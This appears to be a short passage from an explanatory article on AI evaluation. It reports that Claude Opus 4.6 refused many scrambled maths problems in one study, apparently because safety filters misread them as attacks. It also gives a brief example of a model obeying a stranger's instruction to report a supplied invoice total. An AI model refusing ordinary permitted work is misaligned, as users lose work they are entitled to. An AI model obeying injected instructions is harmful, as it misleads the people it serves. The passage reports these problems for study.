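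In Golikov and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52% on average, mostly because it refused to work on the scrambled problems. They suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the strange text as an attack. These refusals are weak evidence of how well the model does mathematics, but a benchmark that counts only right answers scores them as mistakes.

Running code prevents many calculation errors, but it doesn't prevent a language model from following instructions from the wrong person. If the model writes a program that reports a total supplied by a stranger instead of adding up the invoice, the computer will still run it.
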